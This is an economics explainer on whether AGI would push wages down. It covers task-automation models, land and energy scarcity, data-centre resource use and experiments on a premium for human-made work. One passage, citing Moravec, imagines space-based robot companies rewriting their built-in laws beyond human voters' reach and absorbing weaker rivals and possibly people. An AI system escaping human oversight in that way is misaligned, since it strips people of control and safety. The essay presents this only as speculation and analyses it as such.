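| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

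Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the speed of progress and on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios for a wider audience, calls the distribution of complexity the key difference between them. If there is always harder work that only people can do, and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up, wages can rise for ever. If there is a limit, machines reach it and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh think a limit is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite, and Restrepo effectively assumes one in his first premise.

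Given such a limit, the two models agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the return on a unit of capital that does the same work, which is its replication cost. People would earn exactly the same wage with no automation, as Restrepo's theorem allows. The wage "collapses" only relative to the high wages of the years in between. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 in the model's units, and full automation reduces it to 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds, while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. Someone with a mortgage would care more about that fall from today's wage than about what they would have earned without automation.

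Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how far this could go before machines can do everything. Their working paper from Anthropic's research institute, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, covers the years to 2030 and leaves out advances in robotics. In their most extreme scenario, whose likelihood they do not estimate, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labour share falls from 60 per cent to 45, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher. The crate economy followed the same pattern when machines could do only the factory work and deliverers were in demand.

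### When human-run firms disappear

Firms play no real role in any of these models, because the models assume constant returns to scale. Under that assumption, a thousand people produce the same amount whether they work for one company or a hundred. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), drops the assumption and finds that human employers can disappear quite suddenly.

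In their model, people and AI agents differ both in how well they do tasks and in how well they coordinate. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but they also lose more time to meetings and misunderstandings, so there is a best firm size. In their main example, that size is six for workers who score 0.75 for coordination, 34 for those who score 0.95 and 174 for those who score 0.99. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Human firms stay below that point, but Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one AI model might pass it, because they can share their complete working state and pursue the same goal.

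Working in teams initially protects people from being outcompeted by AI. Suppose a firm needs both coding and writing. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing is worth only 1.8 alone, because her weaker skill holds her back. If half the team are coders like her and half are writers with the reverse scores, the team averages 5 at each skill and is worth 5. An AI worth more than 1.8 but less than 5 would therefore outperform each person alone but not the team.

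Wages can still fall. When Imas and colleagues introduce an AI about as capable as the average person working alone, everyone keeps their job, but the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one copy of the AI. Wages fall because AI firms push down the price of what the teams sell.

How people then lose their jobs depends on where the AI improves. In one example, people and AI work in the same firm, and the AI gets better at the tasks. The firm gradually replaces its specialists until none are left. In another, people work in separate human firms, and the AI gets better at coordinating. When its coordination reaches about 0.85, firms staffed only by AI become cheaper, the human firms close, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

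Employment falls abruptly in that second case, but wages need not. Wages generally fall gradually to the outside option, meaning what a person could get without the job, and the firms close when wages reach it. Imas and colleagues find an abrupt fall in wages in a further example, in which the AI's coordination passes 1 while people remain better at the tasks. An AI firm can then keep cutting its costs by growing, until it undercuts every human employer. The fall in wages is steeper in larger markets, but it becomes discontinuous only in the limit of an infinitely large market.

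Imas and colleagues' result differs from Restrepo's because of returns to scale. They prove that if returns are constant and firms assign tasks efficiently, their model gives the same wages as standard task models. In Restrepo's economy, the compute needed to replace a person and the person's wage both settle at positive levels. If AI firms can lower their unit costs without limit by growing, the cost of replicating a person's work has no such floor.

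Current systems seem far from that point. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord which imply that doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. To pass the threshold, output would have to more than double. The estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner, so they probably understate what teams of agents are worth. Imas and colleagues also grant that regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity would likely prevent a single firm from taking over a market.

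The models also differ in what stops wages from falling further. Restrepo's workers can always earn something because their work saves compute. In *Organizing Intelligence*, people whose employers have closed fall back on the outside option. The paper sets its value in advance, at a quarter of the cost of running one AI copy in some examples and at the full cost in others.

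## Competition for land, energy, food and shelter

Whether people could live on the wages in these models depends on the price of food and housing. Both take land and energy, which machines need too.

### Moravec's squeeze

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that machines could drive prices so high that people could not afford to live. His argument reached a wide audience when Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his Wired magazine article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000).

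Moravec compared people to South America's marsupials, which lived apart from northern mammals until a land bridge joined North and South America. Within a few thousand years, northern species with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems had displaced nearly all the marsupials. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot companies would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who could not afford necessities would die out.

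These companies could drive up the price of food without wishing anyone harm. Suppose a landowner rents a field to a wheat farmer for £300 a year, then accepts a robot company's offer of £3,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. To get the field back, the farmer would have to charge enough for his wheat to pay £3,000 himself. If other robot companies then bid £30,000, bread made from that field's wheat would become a luxury.

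Machines might win such a contest because solar panels capture roughly 14 times as much energy per hectare as wheat does. A person eating 2,500 kilocalories a day uses about 120 watts. A hectare that produces eight tonnes of wheat a year yields food energy at an average of about 3,600 watts, enough for 30 people. Solar panels on the same hectare would average around 50,000 watts, even in cloudy Britain. If a machine could do a person's work on 120 watts, the hectare could either run about 400 machines or feed 30 people.

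Moravec did not think the squeeze was inevitable. He wrote that markets are not completely free and that governments could tax robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. His comparison with marsupials is weak because marsupials, unlike people, owned no land and could not pass laws.

In an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) instead expected food and manufactured goods to become much cheaper, partly because robots would make them at low cost and partly because people without jobs would have little to spend. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy. Automation could therefore lower food prices by saving labour and raise them by using up land, and the net effect depends on how scarce land becomes.

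### Barnett's equation

Matthew Barnett put the case for scarcity into standard economic terms in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts from a common formula for an economy's total output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

*L* is labour, which includes AI systems as well as people because he assumes that AGI can replace a person in any job. *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. *W* is land, which stands for any essential resource that investors cannot make more of. *A* is the level of technology. The exponents on labour, capital and land add up to 1, and each equals that input's share of income.

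If every input doubled, including land, output would double too, because a second identical Earth would produce as much as the first. But nobody can double the land, and doubling only labour and capital less than doubles output.

Suppose labour gets 60 per cent of income, capital 30 and land 10, so *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1. AI then multiplies labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays the same. Output rises by a factor of 1,000 to the power of 0.9, or about 501. Labour's 60 per cent is now divided among 1,000 times as many workers, most of them machines, so the wage falls to 501/1,000 of its previous level, or about half. Land's 10 per cent still goes to the same amount of land, so rent rises 501-fold. A day's pay now rents a thousandth as much land as before.

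The table applies these changes to a woman who earns £100 a day and needs £2 worth of land to house and feed her. The amounts are adjusted for changes in the average price of all output.

| | Daily wage | Daily rent of the land she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | £100 | £2 |
| Labour and capital multiplied by 1,000 | £50 | £1,000 |
| The same, with technology twice as productive | £100 | £2,000 |

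Better technology restores her wage but doesn't help her rent the land. A rise in *A* increases wages and rents by the same proportion, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other:

wage / rent = (*a*/*c*) × (*W*/*L*)

A human worker could rent more land with a day's pay only if there were more land or fewer workers, counting both people and machines. She could, however, learn to live on less land.

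The result depends heavily on counting AI as labour, which Tabarrok disputes in *what about the horses*. If AI were only new equipment, it would add to capital (*K*) instead of labour (*L*). Multiplying capital alone by 1,000 raises both the wage and the rent about eightfold, so a day's pay rents as much land as before. The squeeze Barnett describes therefore happens only if machines can replace people throughout the economy, and today's systems probably still resemble equipment in most jobs.

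The formula also fixes land's share of income at 10 per cent, however scarce land becomes. Land's share would rise and wages would fall further if producers found it hard to manage with less land per machine, while wages would fall less if they found it easy.

Buildings and infrastructure may run short before land does. Barnett thinks AI systems could multiply much faster than the physical capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling America's railway network would take a huge effort. If labour grew 1,000-fold and capital only tenfold, the wage in the example would fall by 87 per cent. But AI could also speed up construction and research, so he thinks it plausible that wages will keep rising for many years after AGI arrives.

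*wages under superintelligence*, a blog post, describes how people could lose access to equipment too. Suppose a carpenter earns £100 a day in a workshop and £20 with her bare hands, while a machine makes £500 a day in the same workshop. Machine owners can outbid her for the workshop, so she earns only £20. Building more workshops doesn't help her as long as machine owners will pay more than she can for each new one. The post argues that this could happen even while capital grows quickly.

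Barnett's long-run pessimism rests on limits to technology. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth in *A* must therefore stop at some point, and after that more machines would mean lower wages. This is a good argument that technological progress will end eventually, but not that it will end soon. For people alive today, the important question is whether technology improves faster than machines multiply.

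*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* explains that wages stayed near subsistence before industrialisation because the population grew until it had used up the available farmland and living space. When wages fell below that level, hunger shrank the population, and wages recovered because the remaining workers were more valuable. Barnett points out that hunger would no longer push wages back up if machines could do all the work. Companies would keep adding machines as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, and running a machine might cost less than feeding a person.

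He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He did not calculate these estimates from the formula. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AI make decisions in government and management.

The estimates also concern wages, not welfare. In the same Epoch AI essay, Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could have income from investments, the state or charity. But he doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and they would then have no adequate wage to fall back on.

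### Why Restrepo reaches a different answer

Restrepo proves that AGI would not push total pay below what it would be without any compute. The proof relies on a zone where people could keep working in the old way. Barnett gives figures for what happens to this zone if it needs land.

Before AGI, when the wage was £100, the economy produced about £167 a day for each worker, including £17 for the land that each worker used. After AGI, the same land rents for about £8,350 a day. A zone on rented land would still produce only £167 a worker, so its entire output would cover only about a fiftieth of the rent. Workers can no longer fall back on the old way of life, so wages can drop below their old level.

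Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case, so he and Barnett disagree more about whether to include a fixed resource in the model than about economics. Restrepo still expects the potential for harm to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Restrepo also argues that the total of wages and rents would rise even if the supply of land did not, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example, a worker who owned an equal share of the land would have her daily income from wages and rent rise from £117 to about £8,400. But the income of a worker who owned no land would fall from £100 to £50 a day, while the price of somewhere to live rose 501-fold. Restrepo's reply is right about people as a whole, but it does not settle what happens to tenants.

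In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise indefinitely. But when they add a resource in fixed supply that receives just 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, people are no longer scarce compared with machines, although machines still can't do some tasks.

The reason is that investment slows. As capital accumulates, each extra machine has less of the fixed resource to work with and earns less. Investors eventually stop expanding the stock of machines, because the return on a new one only just covers its wear and compensates them for waiting. Automation continues, and people crowd into fewer tasks until they earn no more than a machine. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their main simulations, that wage would be 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.5 under full automation without a fixed resource.

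Korinek and Suh are unsure which resource would matter most. Chips and chip factories are scarce now, but companies can build more of them. Nobody can make more of the rare minerals that go into chips, and in the very long run the limit might be matter or energy itself. They also model AI that automates research, and in that case wages grow ever faster. They don't combine this effect with scarcity in one model, so their results don't show whether better technology would make up for scarcity, or for how long.

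### What could keep food and housing affordable

Moravec expected automated companies to move to cheap sites that are too hot, cold, dry, poisonous or remote for people. As long as a company's machines work as well in a desert as on a wheat field, it has no reason to pay more for the field, and the price of farmland will depend mainly on the demand for food. This protects people from competition for farmland only until the cheap sites run out. Companies that need cooling water or want to be near their customers also have more reason to compete for land that people use.

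In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) suggested that industry might also leave Earth for the larger resources of the solar system, and that Earth might become a nature reserve subsidised from space. Energy would be plentiful, since the sun gives off about two billion times as much as reaches Earth. In his 1993 essay, he thought high taxes on large and dangerous industrial plants would help push companies off Earth.

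But the same essay describes how some companies in space would lose their ties to Earth and could rewrite the laws built into them, out of reach of human voters. Competition there would be fierce, and stronger companies would absorb weaker ones for their materials and energy. Moravec thought people who stayed on Earth too long might also be absorbed, and suggested that Earth might need a planetary defence. Moving industry into space would lower the pressure on prices, but people would still need some way to stop its owners from coming back for Earth's resources.

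New technology could reduce the amount of land each person needs. In the second row of the table, the woman's land costs 20 times her wage. For rent to take only half her wage, she would have to live on a fortieth of the land. A 20-storey building would achieve much of this reduction for housing, but growing food on so little land is harder. Farmers could grow crops indoors, in many stacked layers under electric lamps. If lamps and plants together turned 2 per cent of the electricity into food energy, feeding one person would take 6,000 watts. Feeding everyone this way would take about two and a half times all the energy people use today. Indoor farming could relieve the shortage of land only if energy became very cheap, for example through the fusion power that Restrepo imagines AI developing.

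Many people already own property, which Barnett's wage figures leave out. A family that owns its house and enough land to feed itself can go on living there however high rents climb, and could become very rich by letting part of the land. But about a third of American households rent their homes, and few families anywhere own the land that grows their food. Owners could also struggle if they had to pay tax on their land's market value. In the example, a yearly tax of a tenth of the rent would cost the woman £100 a day, twice her wage, on a plot that rents for £1,000 a day.

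Governments can also keep machines off some land. If a council allows only farming on a field, a data-centre company can't build there, whatever it offers to pay, and the rent will reflect what farmers can earn from the field. This would work even if machine owners became far richer than everyone else, provided they could not get the rules changed. Land-use rules, like the taxes and transfers that could replace wages, depend on people keeping their political power.

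### What data centres use today

So far, machines use a small share of the world's resources. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity for AI and ordinary computing in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, about a twentieth of the rate at which people consume food energy. The world's 8.2 billion people each consume about 120 watts, or about 980 gigawatts in total.

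The agency expected data-centre use to reach around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which would raise the proportion to about a ninth. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because data centres don't consume food, and farming, transporting and cooking food take much more energy than the food contains.

The land needed to supply this power is also small. At the British solar output used above, 47 gigawatts would take about 940,000 hectares of panels, or 0.06 per cent of the world's cropland. If data centres grew 1,000-fold, as labour and capital did in Barnett's example, and nothing became more efficient, the panels would need an area equal to about 60 per cent of the world's cropland. Growing that much would take about 50 years at the rate the agency projected to 2030. Nobody can reliably extend a six-year projection that far, but the calculation shows that fast growth could turn a small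 use of land into a large one within decades.

Effects on prices are easier to find locally. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had raised the cost of these payments by $9.3 billion for the year from June 2025. Spread evenly, that is about $139 a person, although businesses pay part of it. The monitor estimated the $9.3 billion by calculating what prices would have been without data centres, and did not measure household bills directly.

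Across American states, however, average electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 where demand grew more, according to researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. A grid has large fixed costs, and each customer pays a smaller part of them when the grid sells more power. Both findings can be right, because new demand can lower bills while there is spare capacity and raise them once companies can't build power stations fast enough. The rise at PJM resembles a mild form of Moravec's squeeze, but the supply of power, unlike that of land, can grow as investors build more power stations.

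Water use is modest nationally too. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that generating their electricity consumed around 800 billion more. In 2015, American farms withdrew about that combined amount for irrigation every two days. Local shortages can still occur because water is expensive to move, and a large data centre in a dry county may compete with nearby farms and households.

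Texas has started to ration power by rule as well as by price. A 2025 state law requires large new users, including data centres, to be able to cut their consumption during grid emergencies, and Texas has also paused grid approvals. A company can't get round such rules by bidding more for electricity, though it can build its own power station or move the project to another state.

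## Whether buyers will pay for human work

Restrepo's cap on wages does not apply where customers insist that a person do the work, because compute cannot then replace the worker. Restrepo doubts that customers would insist on this, but other economists think such customers could keep a large part of the workforce employed.

### Two reasons to choose a person

Suppose a potter's bowl sells for £12 and a machine-made bowl for £5. Buyers may think the potter's bowl is better. Or they may think the two are equally good and pay £7 more because a person made one of them. In that case, the £7 is the human-made premium. A shopkeeper could find out which is true by hiding the labels. If customers still chose the potter's bowl, they liked the bowl itself.

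If buyers pay extra for a potter's bowls because a person made them, that premium doesn't depend on how good machines are, so it could survive even if machines surpassed people at everything measurable. A potter whose bowls sell because they are better keeps that advantage only until machines make better ones.

The premium for human work has to be large enough to live on. If a potter makes two bowls an hour, sells them for £12 each and spends £3 on clay and firing for each, she earns £18 an hour. If machine-made bowls then fell to 50p and buyers would pay 40 per cent more for hers, she would get 70p a bowl, which wouldn't cover the clay. A percentage premium on something very cheap is worth very little, so whether people can live on such work depends on how much extra money buyers will pay for each hour of their time.

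### How spending could shift towards people

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls work relational if customers value it partly because a person does it (*What will be scarce?*, 2026). He includes much of teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, along with art and craft. In a conversation published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*), he gave the example of a doctor. Machines could take over her insurance forms and calls to drug companies, but patients might still pay more to hear a diagnosis from her.

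Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. The case doesn't show whether customers valued the barista as a person or the automated shops just gave worse service.

Cheap machine-made goods could create more of these jobs by leaving people with money to spare. Suppose a household spends £2,000 a month, £1,600 on machine-made goods and £400 on human work, and the price of machine-made goods then halves. If the household buys twice as many, it still spends £1,600 and has nothing extra for human work. If it buys only 50% more, it spends £1,200 and can double its spending on human work to £800.

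The shift therefore requires people to tire of machine-made goods fast enough. Each time the quantity of these goods doubles, the value of one more must fall by more than half. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, shows how powerful this condition would be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people whose satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

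where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods each person has and *L* the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, so these people could live quite happily without human work. One more machine-made good adds 10e⁻ᴷ to their satisfaction, and one more unit of human work adds e⁻ᴸ. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these values. The table keeps human work at one unit per person, where a further unit is always worth 0.37.

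| Machine-made goods per person | Value of one more | Share of spending that goes to human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.003 | 93% |

People in this example end up spending nearly all their money on human work because they have so much of everything else, not because they like such work more than they did at the start.

Human work is also a luxury in Trammell's example. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person, someone with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys no human work, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it.

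Imas finds support for a similar shift in economic history. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) uses household data from the United States and India, and post-war data from 39 countries, to explain why economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. According to Imas, the paper attributes more than three-quarters of the change to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He adds that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and that the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

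These figures show that richer people buy more services, but not that they buy them for human contact. A family that hires a mathematics tutor may mainly want its son to pass his exams. Until recently it had to hire a person because no machine could teach him.

### Why Trammell expects the shift to fail

Trammell wrote down the condition but doubts that it will hold, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. People became far richer, but they spent the money on cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6 per cent of national income.

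He makes the same point with soft drinks. Americans now buy many times more of them than they did a century ago, and nothing else is exactly Coca-Cola. Yet the original Coke's share of sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent, because rivals developed other drinks that people liked. If AI can invent new products too, people may never have so much of everything else that they turn to human work.

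Time is another obstacle, because people who spend an evening at the theatre can't spend it on something else. Forethought's essay suggests that machine-made entertainment could become so good that people wouldn't attend a human performance even if it were free. Trammell compares this with passengers who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis and wouldn't take an Uber at any price.

Spending could also go to other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and minerals. And some money may never be spent on consumption. Patel pointed out that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta shares, which he leaves invested. Once robots can build data centres and more robots, the money that owners reinvest will pay no human workers. Those who save the most will also end up with most of the wealth. Imas replied that rich people have usually wanted admiration and ended up spending their fortunes on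 things like libraries. Patel thought those fortunes were spent partly because their owners died.

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but he claims it will stay substantial because relational work includes far more than performing. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also expects people to keep spending on status, because the desire to be ahead of others is never satisfied.

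Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that rich people have spent more than poor people on human services since the Dark Ages, but that the whole population has since become much richer without spending its money as the medieval rich did. Billionaires' purchases today are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy once they are as rich.

This is a good answer to the argument from rich households, but it doesn't settle how much work is relational. The 50 million include school accountants and hospital cleaners, and many of the rest probably have jobs because machines can't yet do them. Imas told Patel that economists have no data on how much extra customers would pay to keep a person in each kind of job. He also said the argument works only if "a human is not a horse", meaning that in enough jobs the work is worth less when a machine does it.

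Even where customers insist on a person, the job may pay less than it used to. This has happened before when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. If a machine makes the diagnosis and a patient only wants a kind person to explain it, the clinic doesn't need someone with ten years of medical training. Trammell thinks a few star entertainers could receive most of the money spent on human work, though he also thinks wages may well rise while the labour share shrinks.

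### Do people want human-made content?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is more confident than either economist. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that people will prefer podcasts, essays and art by other people because people made them. He regards his own "uhms" and factual errors as part of the appeal. He also argues that AI gives each user a different answer, while a human writer gives many readers something in common to talk about. He expects good AI art to make human art more valuable.

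Thompson's evidence is that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, had dropped to 59th in the App Store, below at least ten social apps with human-made content. But people use social apps to keep up with friends, so the ranking doesn't show that they would reject the same video if a machine had made it. Thompson admits that his view may be wishful, since he makes his living from human-made content.

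One practical difficulty is that people often cannot tell human work from AI work. In a 2024 test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, more than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and tried to say which ones a human had made. The median participant got 60 per cent right, and the two most popular pictures were both by AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and guessed its maker. Of these people, 76.6 per cent thought a human had made their favourite, while other participants thought so of the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. Of the people who most disliked AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-generated favourite.

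People may have liked a picture more because they thought a person made it, or they may have assumed a person made it because they liked it. Either way, many of them would have paid extra for machine-made pictures that they took for human work. A premium for human work can support artists only if buyers have labels they can trust.

### An experimental market in computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used real money to test both reasons for choosing a person. Across three preregistered studies, 1,025 Americans designed or bought more than 1,600 computer games.

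In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI agent that rewrote the code. After each round, they tried the result. For comparison, another AI model wrote a single set of instructions to the same agent, with no human help and no chance to test or improve the game.

The designers then became buyers. Each tried another participant's game and named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The computer drew a random price. If it was below the buyer's figure, the buyer paid that price and played the improved game. Otherwise the buyer paid nothing and played the plain version. Under these rules, buyers do best by naming what the game is worth to them.

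In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI and 37 cents for games designed by people. The second study recruited 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and people who make online content. The third recruited 549 new buyers to judge the professionals' games alongside the earlier ones. The professionals' games also scored lower than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations, about half the gap in the first study. Buyers found the AI's games more fun, more creative and more polished than those by the professionals or the earlier human designers. No group of exceptional human designers made games that beat the AI's best.

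The designers hadn't expected this. Before seeing the AI's work, amateurs predicted that their own games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. The AI's instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 89 in total from a professional and 60 from an amateur, so the AI may have won partly because it had more ideas. People's games improved after they watched the AI design one, but still sold for less than the AI's.

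To test whether buyers valued human involvement for its own sake, Conlon and Schwardmann told some of them who had designed each game. If they did value it, the AI's lead should have shrunk. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference well within chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference. Buyers who were told who had made a game had noticed the information, since they remembered it correctly 92.8 per cent of the time, while those who weren't told couldn't guess.

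The experiment can't rule out a small premium for human design. In the first study, the AI's lead fell from 11.8 cents to 7.5 cents when buyers knew whether a person or the AI had designed the game. That is consistent with a premium, but the margin of error was about twice as large as the change. A rough calculation from the combined results suggests that buyers could have been paying up to about 7 cents extra for human design, nearly a fifth of what the human games fetched, but any premium was clearly too small to make human designers the better choice.

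The designers also enjoyed the work. In the first study, about 81 per cent were at least moderately proud of their games, and in 92 per cent of cases they would have given up some money to design a game rather than skip the task. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that AI could displace the kind of work people would most like to keep.

The result may not apply to every market. The market studied sold one kind of product, which people played for about a minute, and the buyers never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann think the result applies to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music or books, where a few stars earn most of the money. They also acknowledge that buyers might pay more if they got to know a designer.

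The human designers also used an AI agent, which wrote all the code. Buyers therefore learned from the label that a person had given a machine three rounds of instructions, which is very different from making something by hand. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that human taste will keep people in charge of machines that do the routine work, but weaker evidence about handmade goods.

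### Where experiments do find a premium

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they were willing to pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. Chen and colleagues review experiments in which people rated the same painting lower for beauty, meaning and worth if they thought AI had made it. AI labels also made music less appealing and news headlines less credible.

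*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) found that these opinions may not affect what people pay. The study gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the rest knew it came from ChatGPT. Partway through, readers had to say how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

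Readers who knew that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, and thought it less authentic and less deserving of publication. But to read the ending, the two groups offered almost the same amount of money (the difference was 0.2 cents) and almost the same amount of work. When asked, 36.6 per cent of participants said they would pay more for a story by a human author. These people rated the AI-labelled story much lower, but they too were willing to pay about as much for its ending.

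By then the readers were halfway through the story and probably wanted to know what happened. Someone choosing a book in a shop might avoid an AI author from the start. The readers also made their choices in private, while some people may buy human-made things partly so that others will notice.

Buyers paid more for art prints made by a person in an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel. Participants bid real money for physical prints, and Imas told Patel that they valued a single print by a person much more than a single print by AI. The researchers also varied the number of copies. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. But he told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, so the size of the effect for AI prints is unclear. In both accounts, exclusivity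 added more value when a person had made the print.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is that people can give an opinion without paying for anything. They can say that a painting lacks soul, or enjoy seeing themselves as buyers who support artists, but they may feel differently when the money comes out of their own bonus. Surveys and ratings therefore probably overstate what human workers could earn.

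But this can't explain why people paid extra for a human-made print and not for a human-designed game. A buyer could hang the print on a wall, show it to visitors and regard it as a link to one artist. The game was a file that anyone could copy, and the buyer was finished with it in a minute. Imas thinks people see AI's work as reproducible even when only one copy exists. If he is right, the premium should be highest for unique objects and personal services and lowest for digital goods, which sell in large numbers. No experiment has varied all these features, so it isn't certain which matters most.

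The amount of AI involved may matter as well. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people valued art less even when AI had only assisted a human artist. In experiments by Horton, summarised by Columbia Business School, joint work by a person and an AI ranked between purely human and purely AI-made art. Artists who use AI to work faster could therefore lose some of the premium. Horton also found that people valued human-made art more highly when they compared it with AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI. Yet buyers in the games market knew that AI had designed some of the games, so a comparison isn't always enough to produce a premium.

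Research reviewed by Chen and colleagues suggests that people resist algorithms for tasks they see as subjective but welcome their advice in some other fields. A client might therefore accept a machine's advice on her pension but still want a person's advice on her marriage. The research also suggests that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Their resistance could fade as machines make fewer mistakes, which would mean that they were never willing to pay more just because a person did the work.

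Care differs from these products because the worker is present while the customer receives it. A player never meets a game's designer, but an old man may spend an hour every morning with the carer who helps him dress. Experiments with games and stories are therefore weak evidence of what he would pay to keep her. The closest evidence comes from Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed*, which reports that people felt less empathy for disaster survivors in a picture if they thought AI had made it, and in some cases were less likely to donate. That suggests human involvement matters more when the purpose is to connect with someone, but findings about pictures may not apply to care.

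Imas proposes measuring the premium directly, by asking customers how much they would pay for the same service if a person did one of the tasks, and how much if a machine did it. For care, the premium would also depend on who has money. An old man may want a human carer as much as a billionaire does, but if his pension covers only a machine, his preference won't create a job.

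## How people would live, and keep political power, without wages

People without wages can live on income from what they own, such as shares or a house they let, or on transfers (money from the state or a charity). If the labour share of income shrinks as Restrepo expects, nearly all income will go to the machines' owners, and everyone else will depend on getting some of it.

### Who would own the machines

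The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because rich people save more and earn better returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a large war interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

They think he was wrong because capital has always needed workers. Suppose ten people in a desert each own a well that earns £100 a day, or £1,000 in all. If each of them digs a second well, water becomes so plentiful that each well earns only £30 a day, and their total income falls to £600. Everyone else gets more water for less money. Similarly, extra hammers have been worth little once every worker had one, and they have made workers more valuable.

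Robots that need no operators would be different, because adding more of them need not greatly reduce what each one earns. If ten robots each earn £100 a day, and adding ten more lowers that only to £95, the owners' total daily income rises from £1,000 to £1,900. The more the owners save, the larger their share of total income becomes.

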